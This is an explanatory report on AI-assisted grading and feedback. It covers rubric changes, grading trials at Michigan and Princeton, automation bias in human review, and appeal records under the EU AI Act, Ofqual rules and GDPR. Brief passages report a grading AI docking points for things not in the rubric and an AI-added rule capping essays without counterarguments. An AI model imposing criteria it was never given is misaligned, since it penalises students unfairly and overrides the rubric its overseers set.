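Suppose the instructor has graded 80 of the 200 history essays before adding the sentence about unnamed historians. The first 80 students faced a stricter rule than the rest, so their essays need grading again. The AI can regrade them in minutes, but reviewing 80 essays at five minutes each takes the instructor six hours and 40 minutes. Rereading only the essays whose suggested score has changed is quicker. That would miss any essay on which the AI failed to apply the new sentence, so the instructor should also reread a random sample of the others.

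Regrading treats all the students alike, but it doesn't make every change to the rubric fair. The sentence about unnamed historians is fair because it clarifies what the rubric already asked for. A new requirement to use archival sources would be unfair because the students did not know about it when they wrote, so it belongs in next year's rubric. Rules that an AI adds need the same scrutiny. If the published rubric never mentioned counterarguments, a rule that caps the score of any essay without one is a new requirement, even if it predicts the instructor's marks well.

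Anyone who later has to explain a grade needs to know which version of the set-up produced the suggested score. A useful record contains the full rubric and prompt, any examples, the model and its settings, and the date of and reason for each change. Each script's entry should identify the version used to score it. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution, so test results for one version may not hold for the next.

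A model's name may not be enough to identify the version used. Temkit points out that some names refer to whichever version the company currently runs, so a later test under the same name could reach a different model. Tang and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT scored the same essays differently on two occasions. An instructor may therefore be unable to reproduce an old score, and should save the AI's original output at the time of grading.

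### Checking the rounds against a separate reference set

If an instructor and an AI agree more closely after each round, the AI may have learned the instructor's standards, or the instructor may have drifted towards the AI's. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows how using reviewed answers as the standard can make an AI look more accurate. In the study, 410 online workers labelled excerpts from community discussions by theme. Workers who saw an LLM's suggestions adopted many of them. The LLM appeared significantly more accurate when its answers were compared with those workers' labels than when the same answers were compared with labels from people who had worked without suggestions.

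A department can avoid this with a reference set that people grade without seeing the AI's scores. Two graders might independently mark 60 scripts and settle their differences. The department then keeps those scripts out of the prompt and the training data, and has the AI grade them again after each round. The invented averages below are for essays whose reference marks average 66 out of 100.

| | AI's average | Average after an instructor's review | Gap between AI and instructor | Gap between AI and reference |
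|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 60 | 64 | 4 | 6 |
| Later round, if the AI has improved | 65 | 65.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Later round, if the instructor has drifted | 61 | 61.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

In both later rounds, the instructor and the AI are only half a point apart, so without the reference marks the department could not tell which had happened.

The reference set loses its value if the instructor also uses it to choose between rubrics. The best of ten versions on the same 60 scripts will have scored highest partly by luck. Harada and colleagues used separate sets of essays to rewrite the rubric, choose the best version and run the final test, which let them see that the revised TOEFL rubric had not improved. A deliberate change to the rubric also makes the old reference marks out of date, so people have to mark the scripts again under the new wording, still without seeing the AI's scores.

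Sixty scripts are too few to detect small gains. If the AI matches the reference grade on 80% of them, the standard error is about five percentage points, twice the gain from GradeHITL's questions.

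## Reviewing and editing AI-drafted comments

A department can check an AI's scores against marks that people agreed on in advance, but it has no equivalent standard for comments. Two instructors who both give the history essay a five may write quite different comments, and both may be right.

An instructor can also use part of a comment. Suppose the AI drafts this for the history essay: "You cite five sources but never weigh them against each other. Your conclusion repeats your introduction." The instructor knows that one paragraph does compare two sources, so they replace the first sentence with praise for that paragraph and keep the second sentence. Another instructor might agree with the whole comment but delete it because the student has misread the question and needs to hear about that first.

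Students act on comments, so a bad comment can do damage that a bad score doesn't. A student who is told that a sound paragraph is wrong may rewrite it and make it worse. Even an accurate comment can fail if it is too vague to act on or gives away the answer. Students do reject some comments. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which students who did not know the source of comments on their academic writing rejected over 40% of the AI's comments and under 20% of their instructors'.

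### How FeedbackWriter drafts a comment

Lu and colleagues built FeedbackWriter for an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. In one assignment, students analysed either a minimum price for almond milk or a tax on farm water. Teaching assistants commented on a first draft, which students then revised for a grade. The software uses GPT-4o, which follows three steps for each rubric item.

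1. It lists every sentence in which the student tries to address the item, and the software highlights them in the essay.
2. It gives a reason and then judges whether the essay meets the item, which requires every element to be present and correct.
3. It drafts a comment. If the essay meets the item, the comment is praise. If not, it is a question that points to the gap without revealing the answer.

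For example, one student discussed the water tax's effect on consumers but not on producers. The AI drafted a comment with a question about who bears the burden of the tax and a suggestion to think about both sides of the market.

The assistant sees this draft next to a standard comment from earlier semesters. They can insert either one, edit it, ask for another draft or write their own. They can also reverse the AI's judgement, which switches the draft between praise and criticism. Students see only what the assistant inserts.

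The course's rubric needed rewriting before the AI could use it. One item said "Perform a thorough welfare analysis". The assistants, who had taken the course, knew this meant discussing the effects on consumers and producers as well as deadweight loss, the value society loses when a market produces the wrong amount. An LLM might accept a discussion of deadweight loss alone. The rewritten item required students to explain why the loss exists and to mention that it is large because the government bought the surplus. The new rubric also defined technical terms, specified which part of the essay an item applied to, and listed acceptable alternatives.

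Specific wording like this makes an item easier to judge, but a student may lose marks for a good analysis that the rubric's author didn't anticipate. The assistants who worked without AI had the same detailed rubric, so the rewritten rubric can't explain the differences between the two groups in the trial.

### How the trial assigned students and scored revisions

The trial ran from January to April 2025 with 354 students, 11 assistants and two assignments. The assistants handled 1,366 essays, counting both first drafts and revisions. On the first assignment, some assistants used FeedbackWriter and the rest used a version of the same screen without AI suggestions. The groups swapped for the second assignment. This crossover design lets researchers compare the same assistants and students under both conditions.

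Lu and colleagues randomly assigned the assistants along with their class sections, although the paper's abstract describes the students as randomly assigned. Students had chosen their sections by meeting time and availability. The two groups had similar exam scores before the trial, but with only 11 assistants, the result is less certain than if the 354 students had been assigned individually. The statistical model accounts for differences in how well each assistant's students do, but it assumes that the AI helps every assistant equally.

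The swap could also have made the AI's benefit look smaller than it was, because assistants who had seen the AI's questions on the first assignment could imitate them on the second, when they had no AI. Several said they wanted to do this but lacked the time.

Assistants graded the revisions with the same version of the software they had used to write comments. Those with AI therefore saw its judgement of each rubric item while grading, which alone could have raised or lowered the grades they gave. To avoid this problem, Lu and colleagues measured revision quality with scores from GPT-4o instead of the assistants' grades. GPT-4o scored every draft from both groups, using the same rubric-based method as FeedbackWriter.

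This treats both groups alike, but the model that scored the revisions had also helped tell some students what to fix. If GPT-4o misreads a rubric item, students with AI-assisted comments are more likely to revise their essays to fit the misreading, and GPT-4o will then give them higher scores for it. An expert checked 60 essays on 35 rubric items each and agreed with GPT-4o on 84.6% of the judgements. That leaves about five disputed items per essay, while the measured benefit of AI-assisted comments was about two items. The errors would largely cancel out if GPT-4o made the same ones in both groups, but the 84.6% covers both groups together, so it can't show whether this happened. Scoring by human markers who did not know which comments a student had received would be a better test.

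### Better revisions without a better test score

The table shows average results with and without AI suggestions. GPT-4o scored the drafts, and people who did not know which group each student was in graded the later test.

| | With AI suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 47% | 50% |
| Revised draft | 69% | 67% |
| Improvement | 23 points | 17 points |
| Later test | 59% | 56% |
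| Words of comments per essay | 286 | 157 |

Lu and colleagues found that AI-assisted comments raised the revised draft's score by about five points out of 100, after adjusting for the first draft and other differences. They report an effect size of 0.50, roughly a move from the 50th to the 70th percentile. But the revised scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so five points is about 0.3 standard deviations, which would move the median student to about the 62nd percentile. They seem to have calculated the 0.50 with a smaller measure of spread, perhaps the variation that remains after the adjustments.

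Revisions also scored about half a point higher for each of the AI's critical comments that an assistant had inserted. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups because the assistants chose how many comments to insert, and those who inserted more may also have read the essay more carefully.

The day after the revision was due, students could take an optional test on the same economic ideas for extra credit. After adjustment, students who received comments without AI scored 0.7 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The adjustment also held the quality of the revision constant, so it would leave out any learning that came from writing a better revision. That omitted learning is probably tiny, because in the same analysis a revision that scored five points higher went with a test score less than half a point higher.

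Differences in who took the optional test are unlikely to have hidden a benefit either. About 77% of students took it after AI-assisted comments, compared with 85% after comments without AI. If weaker students were more likely to skip it, the lower participation would have raised the AI group's average.

Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision gives students too little practice with each idea to affect a test. That is plausible, but students can also fix an essay by answering the question in the margin without learning to spot the same gap next time. Michigan Engineering announced in *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* that AI can help instructors "improve learning outcomes", but the trial supports that claim only if a better revision counts as a learning outcome.

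### What assistants kept, changed and reversed

In the AI condition, assistants sent 6,121 comments. About 51% began as an AI draft and 22% as a standard comment from an earlier semester. Assistants edited 806 of these drafts and standard comments after inserting them, or about 18%. They asked for a new AI draft only 230 times, because typing a correction was easier than reading another attempt.

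Many edits added something that the AI's instructions had ruled out or that its item-by-item method had missed. The AI was told not to reveal answers, so its questions could be too general for a student who was nearly right. One student called almond milk and oat milk "substitutes", but the rubric required "substitutes in consumption", so an assistant kept the AI's comment and added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" Other assistants quoted the sentence that needed work, or shortened a comment because busy students skip long ones.

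Assistants had to read all the comments together to catch some problems. A student who confuses demand with quantity demanded may fail several rubric items for the same reason. FeedbackWriter would draft a separate comment on each item, and all of them might be accurate. Assistants replaced them with a single comment on the underlying mistake. Someone who approved the drafts one at a time could easily miss that they should be combined.

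The assistants also reversed 11.3% of the AI's judgements about whether an essay met a rubric item. They said the AI was usually too strict, and they preferred that to leniency. They could look in the essay for an item the AI had marked as missing, but they had less reason to look when it had wrongly marked an item as met. One assistant said that in that case "I might skip over something", which would be an omission error.

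GPT-4.1 classified 89% of the criticisms and suggestions in AI-assisted comments as actionable, compared with 76% in comments written without AI. It classified 97% of all AI-assisted comments as supportive in tone, compared with 81% of the others. Accuracy differed less, at 97.6% with AI and 96.0% without. The model's ratings agreed closely with those of two researchers, who labelled samples of 100 comments without knowing which group they came from.

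Assistants spent about as long on each essay with the AI as without it, but wrote nearly twice as many words. One still described working with the AI as "much quicker". The AI can therefore help a course provide fuller comments, but it doesn't reduce the hours its assistants work.

### Optional comments after grading

Assistants in the Michigan course had to comment on every draft, but in the Princeton machine-learning course that Mahinpei and colleagues studied, comments were optional and assistants had rarely written them. Their trial therefore tested whether giving assistants AI-drafted comments makes them more likely to comment at all. The trial covered four homework assignments in autumn 2025, with 11 assistants and 88 students.

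Each assistant graded all the answers to a question. When the assistant clicked a button to mark grading as finished, the software displayed either a draft by OpenAI's o4-mini or a message that none was available. For each assignment, Mahinpei and colleagues randomly split the students into two groups, and they alternated between questions which group's answers came with drafts. This let them compare answers to the same question, graded by the same assistant, with and without a draft, which makes the design stronger than assigning drafts by whole sections.

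Drafts raised the share of answers that received a comment by 10.8 percentage points. Assistants commented on about 32% of answers that came with a draft, which implies a rate of about 22% without one. Average comment length also rose by 40 characters per answer, counting answers with no comment as zero.

The true effect of having a draft could be larger or smaller than the measured difference. Some assistants saved useful drafts and adapted them for other students, possibly including students whose answers came without a draft, which would shrink the measured difference. But the message announcing a draft may also have reminded assistants to comment. No group received a plain reminder or a generic template, so the trial can't show how much of the increase required AI.

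Students rated the comments they received as about equally useful in both conditions, at 3.48 out of 5 with drafts and 3.47 without. These ratings come only from students who received a comment and chose to rate it, so they don't capture the benefit of receiving a comment instead of none. Three course experts, who did not know which comments had involved AI, compared pairs of comments on answers with the same score. They preferred the comment from the AI condition in 65 of 105 pairs and the other comment in 4, and had no preference in 36. Most preferences were mild, and the experts usually preferred a comment because it was more specific.

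The instructors had asked for drafts to appear after grading so that assistants would judge the answer first. The draft also worked as a second check on the score. In 3.9% of cases, or about 55 answers, assistants said after seeing it that they would have given a lower grade. Several said it had caught an error they had missed, particularly in long answers. Nobody checked whether the lower grades would have been fairer, and in an earlier proof-based course a similar OpenAI model often treated minor mistakes as major ones.

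### Why human review limits the time saved

The drafts did not save time in the Princeton trial either. Time per character of comment did not change significantly, and assistants spent 10.6 seconds more per answer on the comment stage. For 200 answers, that is about 35 extra minutes and 22 extra comments, or just over a minute and a half for each additional comment. The assistants spent part of that time reading drafts they didn't use.

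Mahinpei and colleagues argue that the drafts made comments easier to start but left most of the remaining work to the assistant. Whoever is responsible for a comment has to read the draft, compare it with the student's answer, decide whether the criticism is right and fix the wording. Checking the draft adds a step that writing from scratch doesn't require. One assistant said the work took longer because they had to proofread the draft to confirm the error it identified.

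If a person properly reviews every draft, the AI can save only the time it takes to find the problem and phrase the comment. For a short comment, checking the draft may take longer than that. The same limit applies to reviewing scores.

Assistants can save time by checking less. Late in the semester, one Princeton assistant stopped reading the drafts and concentrated on grading. This did no harm because the software never sent ignored drafts to students. If it had sent each draft unless the assistant objected, students would have received comments that the assistant had not read. Another assistant suggested that the AI could automatically grade half of the questions to encourage assistants to comment on the rest.

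The AI drafts raised commenting by 8 to 13 percentage points on all four assignments, but assistants wrote fewer comments as the semester went on, with or without drafts. The drafts didn't give them more time or a stronger reason to comment.

Neither university trial had a comparison group that received unreviewed AI comments. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that sending comments without review becomes more attractive if the main aim is to save time. They cite the reversed judgements and edited comments as signs that review adds something, but don't measure how much it improved the students' revisions.

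### When the comment and the score disagree

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* describes how 19 schoolteachers in Washington state used Colleague AI, a platform that supplied both comments and scores, in 33 classes with 936 pieces of student work in 2025. The teachers trusted its comments more than its scores, partly because some scores were obviously wrong. A marine biology teacher found the comments fairly accurate, but the software had marked some students out of 20 on an assessment worth 10 points. An engineering teacher reported that it deducted points for things not in the rubric.

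An English teacher's students were confused when they received very positive comments with a low score, and they asked whether the grade was accurate. In such a case, the score or the comment may be wrong, or both may be right but the comment leaves out why the student lost points. The teacher has to reread the student's work and make both the score and the comment consistent with it, because editing the comment to fit the score could leave a wrong score in place.

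Although teachers valued the comments more than the scores, 42% of the 13 who completed the survey (only about five teachers) said the comments were not useful, including 18% (about two) who called them incorrect or misleading. The teachers were volunteers and may have been more favourable to AI than most. Two of the seven researchers worked for a company, Hensun Innovation.

In the pilot, review could also come too late, because teachers could let students see the AI's comments and resubmit before the teacher responded. This gave students quick advice, which some struggling writers liked, but a student could act on a wrong comment before anyone corrected it. In the average class, about 9% of students submitted work more than once.

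Some of the teachers' edits had more to do with their relationship with the class than with accuracy. One teacher asked a chatbot to rewrite the comments as a single paragraph in a "teacher voice". A science teacher thought the AI's comments were better than their own, but the students didn't want AI to grade all their work because they wanted the teacher to notice their jokes and emotions. A rewritten comment can sound as if the teacher has read the work closely when they haven't, which is one reason to disclose the AI's role.

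### What adoption rates can and cannot show

Adoption rates show whether people find a tool's drafts worth using, but the rates depend on what is counted. In both university trials, just over half of the comments sent in the AI condition drew on an AI draft, but assistants used a much smaller share of all the drafts offered. FeedbackWriter drafted a comment for each of 24,853 rubric items, and assistants inserted 3,141 (13%). In the Princeton trial, assistants used about 248 of 1,410 drafts (18%). Many of the unused drafts were probably fine but unnecessary, such as praise for a correct answer.

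People use drafts that they don't rate highly. Graduate assistants at Princeton used a draft in 82% of their comments but rated the drafts' usefulness at 2.8 out of 5 on average. Undergraduate assistants used one in 41% of their comments and gave an average rating of 3.3.

The average amount of editing also doesn't show how carefully assistants reviewed the drafts. Mahinpei and colleagues measured the overlap between each draft and the final comment on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.60, and they concluded that assistants adapted the drafts instead of copying them. But the average includes comments that assistants wrote without using the draft. If the 54% of comments that used a draft had an overlap of 0.95, and the other 46% had an overlap of 0.20, the average would be about 0.60. The interviews are better evidence of adaptation, because several assistants described cutting and rewording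 the drafts.

A low rate of reversals is just as ambiguous. Michigan Engineering reports that assistants "agreed with" about 88% of the AI's judgements, but the software counted any judgement they left alone as approved. The expert who checked GPT-4o's scoring disagreed with 15.4% of its judgements, while the assistants reversed 11.3%. Even if every reversal was right, about 4% of the judgements, or more than one per essay, would still have been wrong by the expert's standard. The comparison is rough because it relies on one expert and a sample of 60 essays.

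Reversals also fell between the two assignments, from 4.7 per first draft to 0.7. Lu and colleagues attribute this to clearer rubric items, which is plausible. But the groups had swapped, so different assistants were using the AI on the second assignment. They may have been less inclined to question it, which would produce the same logs.

Experts could test whether review improves comments by comparing each AI draft with the version the assistant sent, without knowing which was which. The Princeton experts instead compared comments from the two conditions, which shows that the AI and assistant together worked well but not what the assistant's editing added. A department could also plant drafts that criticise something the student got right and count how many reach the student unchanged.

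## The authority and responsibility the instructor keeps

An instructor can have the final say over every score and comment and still have little control over them. Suppose an instructor approves 200 suggested scores for history essays in ten minutes, an average of three seconds each. The instructor had full formal authority because the software allowed any score to be overridden, but three seconds is barely enough time to open an essay, let alone read it and decide whether the score is right.

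### What an instructor needs to use an override

The instructor's most obvious constraint is time. Reading all 200 essays at five minutes each takes nearly 17 hours. If the department pays for two hours, the instructor can read 24 essays properly, and the department has in effect decided that the AI will grade the other 176.

The instructor also needs to see the student's work as submitted. A screen that shows only the score and the AI's reason for it lets the instructor check whether the reason supports the score, but not whether the reason is true.

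When time is short, it helps to know what kinds of error the AI makes, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which essays to check. For example, an instructor who has learned from an audit sample that the AI bunches its marks near the middle of the scale can spend the two hours on essays that look unusually strong or weak.

Graders must also be able to disagree with the AI safely. A teaching assistant on a short contract may hesitate to override scores if the course leader tracks override rates, or if only overrides require a written justification. A department can help by keeping override counts out of staff appraisals.

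Instructors can also lose the skill they need to override an AI grade. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026, Williamson considers what would happen if AI replaced most human examiners in England. Many examiners are practising teachers who bring what they learn from marking back to their classrooms. With fewer examiners, schools would lose that expertise, and exam boards would have fewer people able to step in when the AI failed.

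### Who answers for a wrong grade

A company built the software used for the 200 grades, the university bought it and set the workload, and the instructor clicked "approve". The student usually deals with the university, which awards the grade. In England's public exams, the examiner and the exam board currently share responsibility for a mark. Williamson warns that the public may find accountability harder to follow once an AI is involved.

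A fair way to divide the blame is by what each party could control. An instructor who had 17 paid hours to read the essays and did not is responsible for the errors that reading them would have caught. If the department allowed only two hours, it is mostly responsible for the unread essays, though the instructor should not have signed them off as reviewed. The company is responsible for faults it knew about and did not disclose.

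Whether an instructor exercised judgement over a mark can matter in an appeal as well as morally. Students at universities in England and Wales can take unresolved complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which can examine whether the university followed fair procedures but cannot review academic judgement. A student whose instructor approved the mark in three seconds could argue that nobody exercised academic judgement, and that the complaint is therefore about procedure.

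### What record an appeal needs

Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, said that a student should be able to ask why the examiner gave a particular mark and to have a different human being look at the work. The House of Commons Education Committee published his evidence as *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026).

AI makes the first of these harder, even when it gives a fluent reason for every score. Williamson cites research showing that the reasoning a model writes does not necessarily match the process that produced its answer. In a study of GPT-4 as a marker, the researchers warned that the model's reasons might be rationalisations of scores that depended on biasing features of the text. A saved AI reason can point an appeal panel to the relevant passage, but it is poor evidence of why the student got that mark, so the panel also needs a reason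 in the instructor's own words.

The reasons people give for their decisions can also be rationalisations. Williamson describes a dispute over whether critics hold AI to a double standard. Zerilli and colleagues argue that modern AI is not much more opaque than a human decision-maker. Maclure replies that people make important decisions inside institutions designed to make up for individual failings. A judge works within a system of courts, and an examiner has training, practice scripts and a supervisor who monitors the marks. This is a good reason to assess the whole process instead of the marker alone. By that standard, an AI whose scores people regularly audit might be more accountable than a lecturer whose marks nobody checks. The instructor who approved 200 scores in ten minutes did not exercise individual judgement or provide a working check.

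The table suggests what a university should keep.

| Question in an appeal | Record that helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the AI receive all the student's work? | The submitted file and the text or images sent to the AI |
| Which standard applied? | The rubric, prompt and model version in use that day |
| Did a person judge the work? | The instructor's name, any mark entered before seeing the AI's, and how long the script was open |
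| Why did the student get this mark? | The instructor's own reason, alongside the AI's |
| Could other students have the same problem? | The AI's scores and reasons for the whole batch, sorted by rubric item |

The time log is better evidence that an instructor didn't read a script than that they did. The instructor almost certainly did not read a script that was open for three seconds, but may have either read one that was open for five minutes or left it open while doing something else.

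The last row of the table reflects a problem that Bauckham raised with the MPs. If a human reviewer finds that the AI marked one answer wrongly, the same error may have affected other candidates, including those who never asked for a review, because the same system marked them all. In the earlier history example, the AI wrongly refused credit to four of 20 students because they had not named the historians they compared. At that rate, about 40 students in a class of 200 would have lost marks. If one of them appeals and the university corrects only that grade, about 39 remain wrong. Appeals are also rare, as in Estonia's national exams. A successful appeal against an AI score should therefore lead to a check of the rest of the batch, much as the contractor in Massachusetts rescored other essays after one teacher's query.

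### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists the evaluation of learning outcomes as a high-risk use of AI at every level of education. *Education and vocational training*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act help desk, explains that this is because such systems may determine the course of a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living. High-risk systems are legal, but the provider (usually the company that develops the system) and the deployer (here, the school or university) take on extra duties. An amendment postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

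Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware that they may rely on the AI too much (automation bias), especially when it makes recommendations and a person decides.

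Awareness is a modest goal, since the Greek teachers were already wary of AI grading and still corrected only about half of the error when the AI graded too harshly. Article 14 does not require reviewers to catch any particular share of errors, and a provider might satisfy much of it with a clear manual, a warning and an override button.

The university's duties as deployer, set out in Article 26, come closer to what the instructor needs. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include reading time, although the Act sets no minimum. If the instructor approved 200 scores in ten minutes because the university allowed no more time, the university might be in breach of Article 26 even if the software complied with Article 14.

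Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is short for education, since a student who appeals in June against a mark from October could find that the log has been deleted. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role when a decision based on its output significantly affects them in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

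When an instructor grades with an ordinary chatbot, the company behind it may not have intended it for that use. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A university that tells its staff to grade with a general chatbot could therefore take on duties it is poorly placed to meet, such as documenting how the system works.

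### The narrow exceptions for grading tools

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a vendor cannot avoid these duties by promising that an instructor always makes the final decision. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system, and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. High-risk systems are required to have human oversight, so having it cannot make a system low-risk. The guidelines are a consultation draft, and a university should rely on the final version once the Commission adopts one.

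Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. A system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment that has not yet begun. The provider decides whether an exception applies, but the Commission, in its draft, tells providers to interpret all four narrowly. No exception applies to a system that profiles people, which broadly means using their personal data to evaluate or predict things about them.

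The table gives the European Commission's own examples from education. The page does not indicate whether they are draft or final.

| Tool | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes grades for work that counts towards a final evaluation | High-risk | It affects the student's grade |
| Writes progress reports that a teacher later uses for grades | High-risk | Its feedback ends up influencing the grade |
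| Corrects pronunciation, for the student's use only | Outside the category | Teachers do not use it for grades |
| Calculates a weighted average of existing grades | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Checks a teacher's exam paper for unclear wording | Exempt | Improves finished human work |
| Flags unusual changes in an instructor's past grading | Exempt | Detects patterns, and a person investigates |

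The second example matters because much schoolwork is used both to guide learning and to set grades. A product described as a feedback tool is still high-risk if the company intends teachers to use its reports for grades. FeedbackWriter, the commenting tool from the Michigan trial, would probably be high-risk in the EU because the assistants also saw its judgements while grading the revised essays.

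The exception for grading patterns covers software that compares an instructor's new marks with earlier ones. If an instructor who has always given high marks for a certain type of answer suddenly gives one group low marks for it, the software can flag the change, and a second person can investigate and correct the grades if necessary. Under the European Commission's draft, the instructor must finish grading before the software makes this comparison. The software must not work out its own criteria and propose a new assessment. Nobody may change a grade because of a flag without "proper" human review. That review must be meaningful and comprehensive and consider the evidence behind the original mark, so spending three seconds on each flag would not qualify.

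These limits may exclude the outlier check that researchers tried on sociology exams, because the AI produced a new mark for every exam instead of comparing the instructor's marks with past patterns. A provider could try to claim the exception for improving finished work, since the draft mentions tools that flag errors in such work. But the draft also excludes from this exception tools that offer a substantially different result, and a new mark could count as one.

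A department could lose the exemption if it also used the software to manage its staff. The draft's example of an acceptable pattern check concerns public officials and specifies that the system does not evaluate their performance. Ranking instructors by how often they depart from a pattern would fall outside that example, and would also discourage them from overriding scores.

A vendor also cannot avoid the rules by dividing a product into harmless parts. If one module sorts the answers, another compares them with the rubric and a third turns the result into a grade, the Commission would treat all three as a single system.

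### Why AI may not be the sole marker in England

England's rule for public qualifications is stricter than the EU's because it limits what the AI may do. In September 2023, Ofqual told exam boards that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its regulations, which require human judgement in marking (Ofqual, 2024). It also cited possible bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Ofqual calls its approach precautionary. It oversees about 11 million certificates a year from some 240 awarding organisations, so a flawed system could affect many people before anyone noticed.

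The rule rests partly on Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person" who uses criteria to judge what a learner has achieved, as Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains to the colleges that use its courses. The rule also applies when a school or college marks the work itself. It covers regulated qualifications such as GCSEs, A levels and many vocational awards, but not university degrees or everyday classwork. Bauckham told the House of Commons Education Committee about a visit to Reading College, where an English teacher had built an AI tool to help mark practice work for students retaking their GCSE. He was impressed by the feedback, and advised students who use AI on their own to check it with a teacher.

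If the 200 history essays were part of an A level, the AI would not be the sole marker in name, because a person would have approved every mark. But the definition of an assessor requires using criteria to judge the work, and that person would not have done so. The approvals would appear to break the rule in substance.

Ofqual has not settled how much human involvement is enough. Williamson's options are to have people mark every answer a second time, mark only some again, or monitor the statistics without reading individual answers. Marking everything again provides the most oversight but loses much of the time AI saves. Williamson mostly describes the rule as a ban on AI as the sole means of determining a mark, but in one place extends it to AI as the "sole or primary marker". The difference matters for the proposal to have an AI score Estonia's exam essays first, because that AI would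 arguably be the primary marker, though not the only one.

Williamson leaves open the future use of AI marking but calls for evidence about the particular qualification, its questions and its candidates, because good results in one exam may not carry over to another. Agreement with human marks is not enough, since an AI and an examiner can give the same mark based on different features of an answer. English-language tests can spread the cost of gathering this evidence because they reuse similar tasks for many years, but most GCSE and A-level questions appear only once. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), a summary of its thinking at the time, describes AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking" but promising for training examiners and checking their work.

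Ofqual published a revised policy on 16 July 2026, with more emphasis on efficiency, innovation and growth. The rule on sole marking appears to stand. *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, from BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children, reproduces an announcement that describes the regulatory approach as unchanged.

The assessment-technology sector wants to move faster. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that nobody should expect AI to be perfect, since human examiners get tired and drift from the standard. It cites a project in which AI marks matched moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, with low-confidence responses sent to people. The association is right to compare AI with human marking, but a 91% match rate means up to 1,800 mismatches in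 every 20,000 responses, and the association does not report how many of these were in the responses people reviewed.

### Solely automated decisions in data-protection law

Data-protection law addresses the three-second approval more directly. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A weekly quiz grade would rarely have such effects, but the grade on an exam that determines whether a student graduates probably would. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the basis is contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A university would struggle to rely on consent, because students may not feel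 free to refuse.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person is involved. European data-protection authorities advise that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The instructor had the authority and presumably the competence, but considered almost none of the data.

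The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored how likely people were to repay their debts, and a lender refused one of them a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency, which understood the score, could deny having decided anything, and the law would have a gap.

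The court did not consider education, but grading is a close parallel. If instructors almost always adopt an AI company's scores, the company's scoring could itself count as the decision. Accepting all 200 scores suggests strong reliance on the AI, but an instructor who read every essay might also accept them all.

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Three seconds of review per essay would be hard to defend as meaningful. But the consequences differ from those in the EU, because UK law now permits most significant automated decisions, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive information such as health data. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention.

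A token review can therefore leave students worse off than an openly automated grade. If the university counts the instructor's click as a human decision, it may not offer these safeguards, and students won't know to ask for them.

Students may be able to find out how their work was graded by requesting their data. In a 2017 case brought by Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. By the same logic, an AI's suggested score and the reason given for it are probably personal data too, so a student in the EU could ask for a copy.

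### What students expect and need to know

Ofqual describes a high-stakes qualification as a social contract in which students work for years on the understanding that trained examiners who know the subject will judge their work. Williamson adds that such expectations can come from an explicit promise or from long practice. A university that has always used human markers may therefore have made an implicit promise, and a sentence about AI in this year's privacy notice would be an unfair way to withdraw it.

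When England cancelled exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the original plan was to use a statistical model to help set grades. Bauckham told the MPs that the arrangements separated grades too far from students' own work and did not hold public confidence. The model did not read essays, so the episode is weak evidence about AI marking, but it does show that people may reject a system because of how it reaches grades, regardless of its average accuracy.

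There is less direct evidence about what students think of AI graders. Williamson reviews research showing that attitudes to AI depend on the exact use, how useful and trustworthy it seems, and who bears the risk. Students who are familiar with chatbots will not necessarily accept an AI examiner. Students in the Washington state pilot were divided even about AI's role in classwork. Some students may also write differently for a machine. Williamson quotes researchers who ask what happens to writers who know that the reader cannot really understand or react to their work.

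Expert approval will not settle these concerns, because a marking system could be accurate enough to satisfy statisticians and regulators and still make no sense to the students it grades. Williamson mentions AcaWriter, a classroom tool whose feedback comes with a reminder that it "does not really understand your writing the way people do". The reminder is honest and useful during practice, when a student can ignore bad advice. But a student who has seen it for years may reasonably ask why similar software is marking their final exam.

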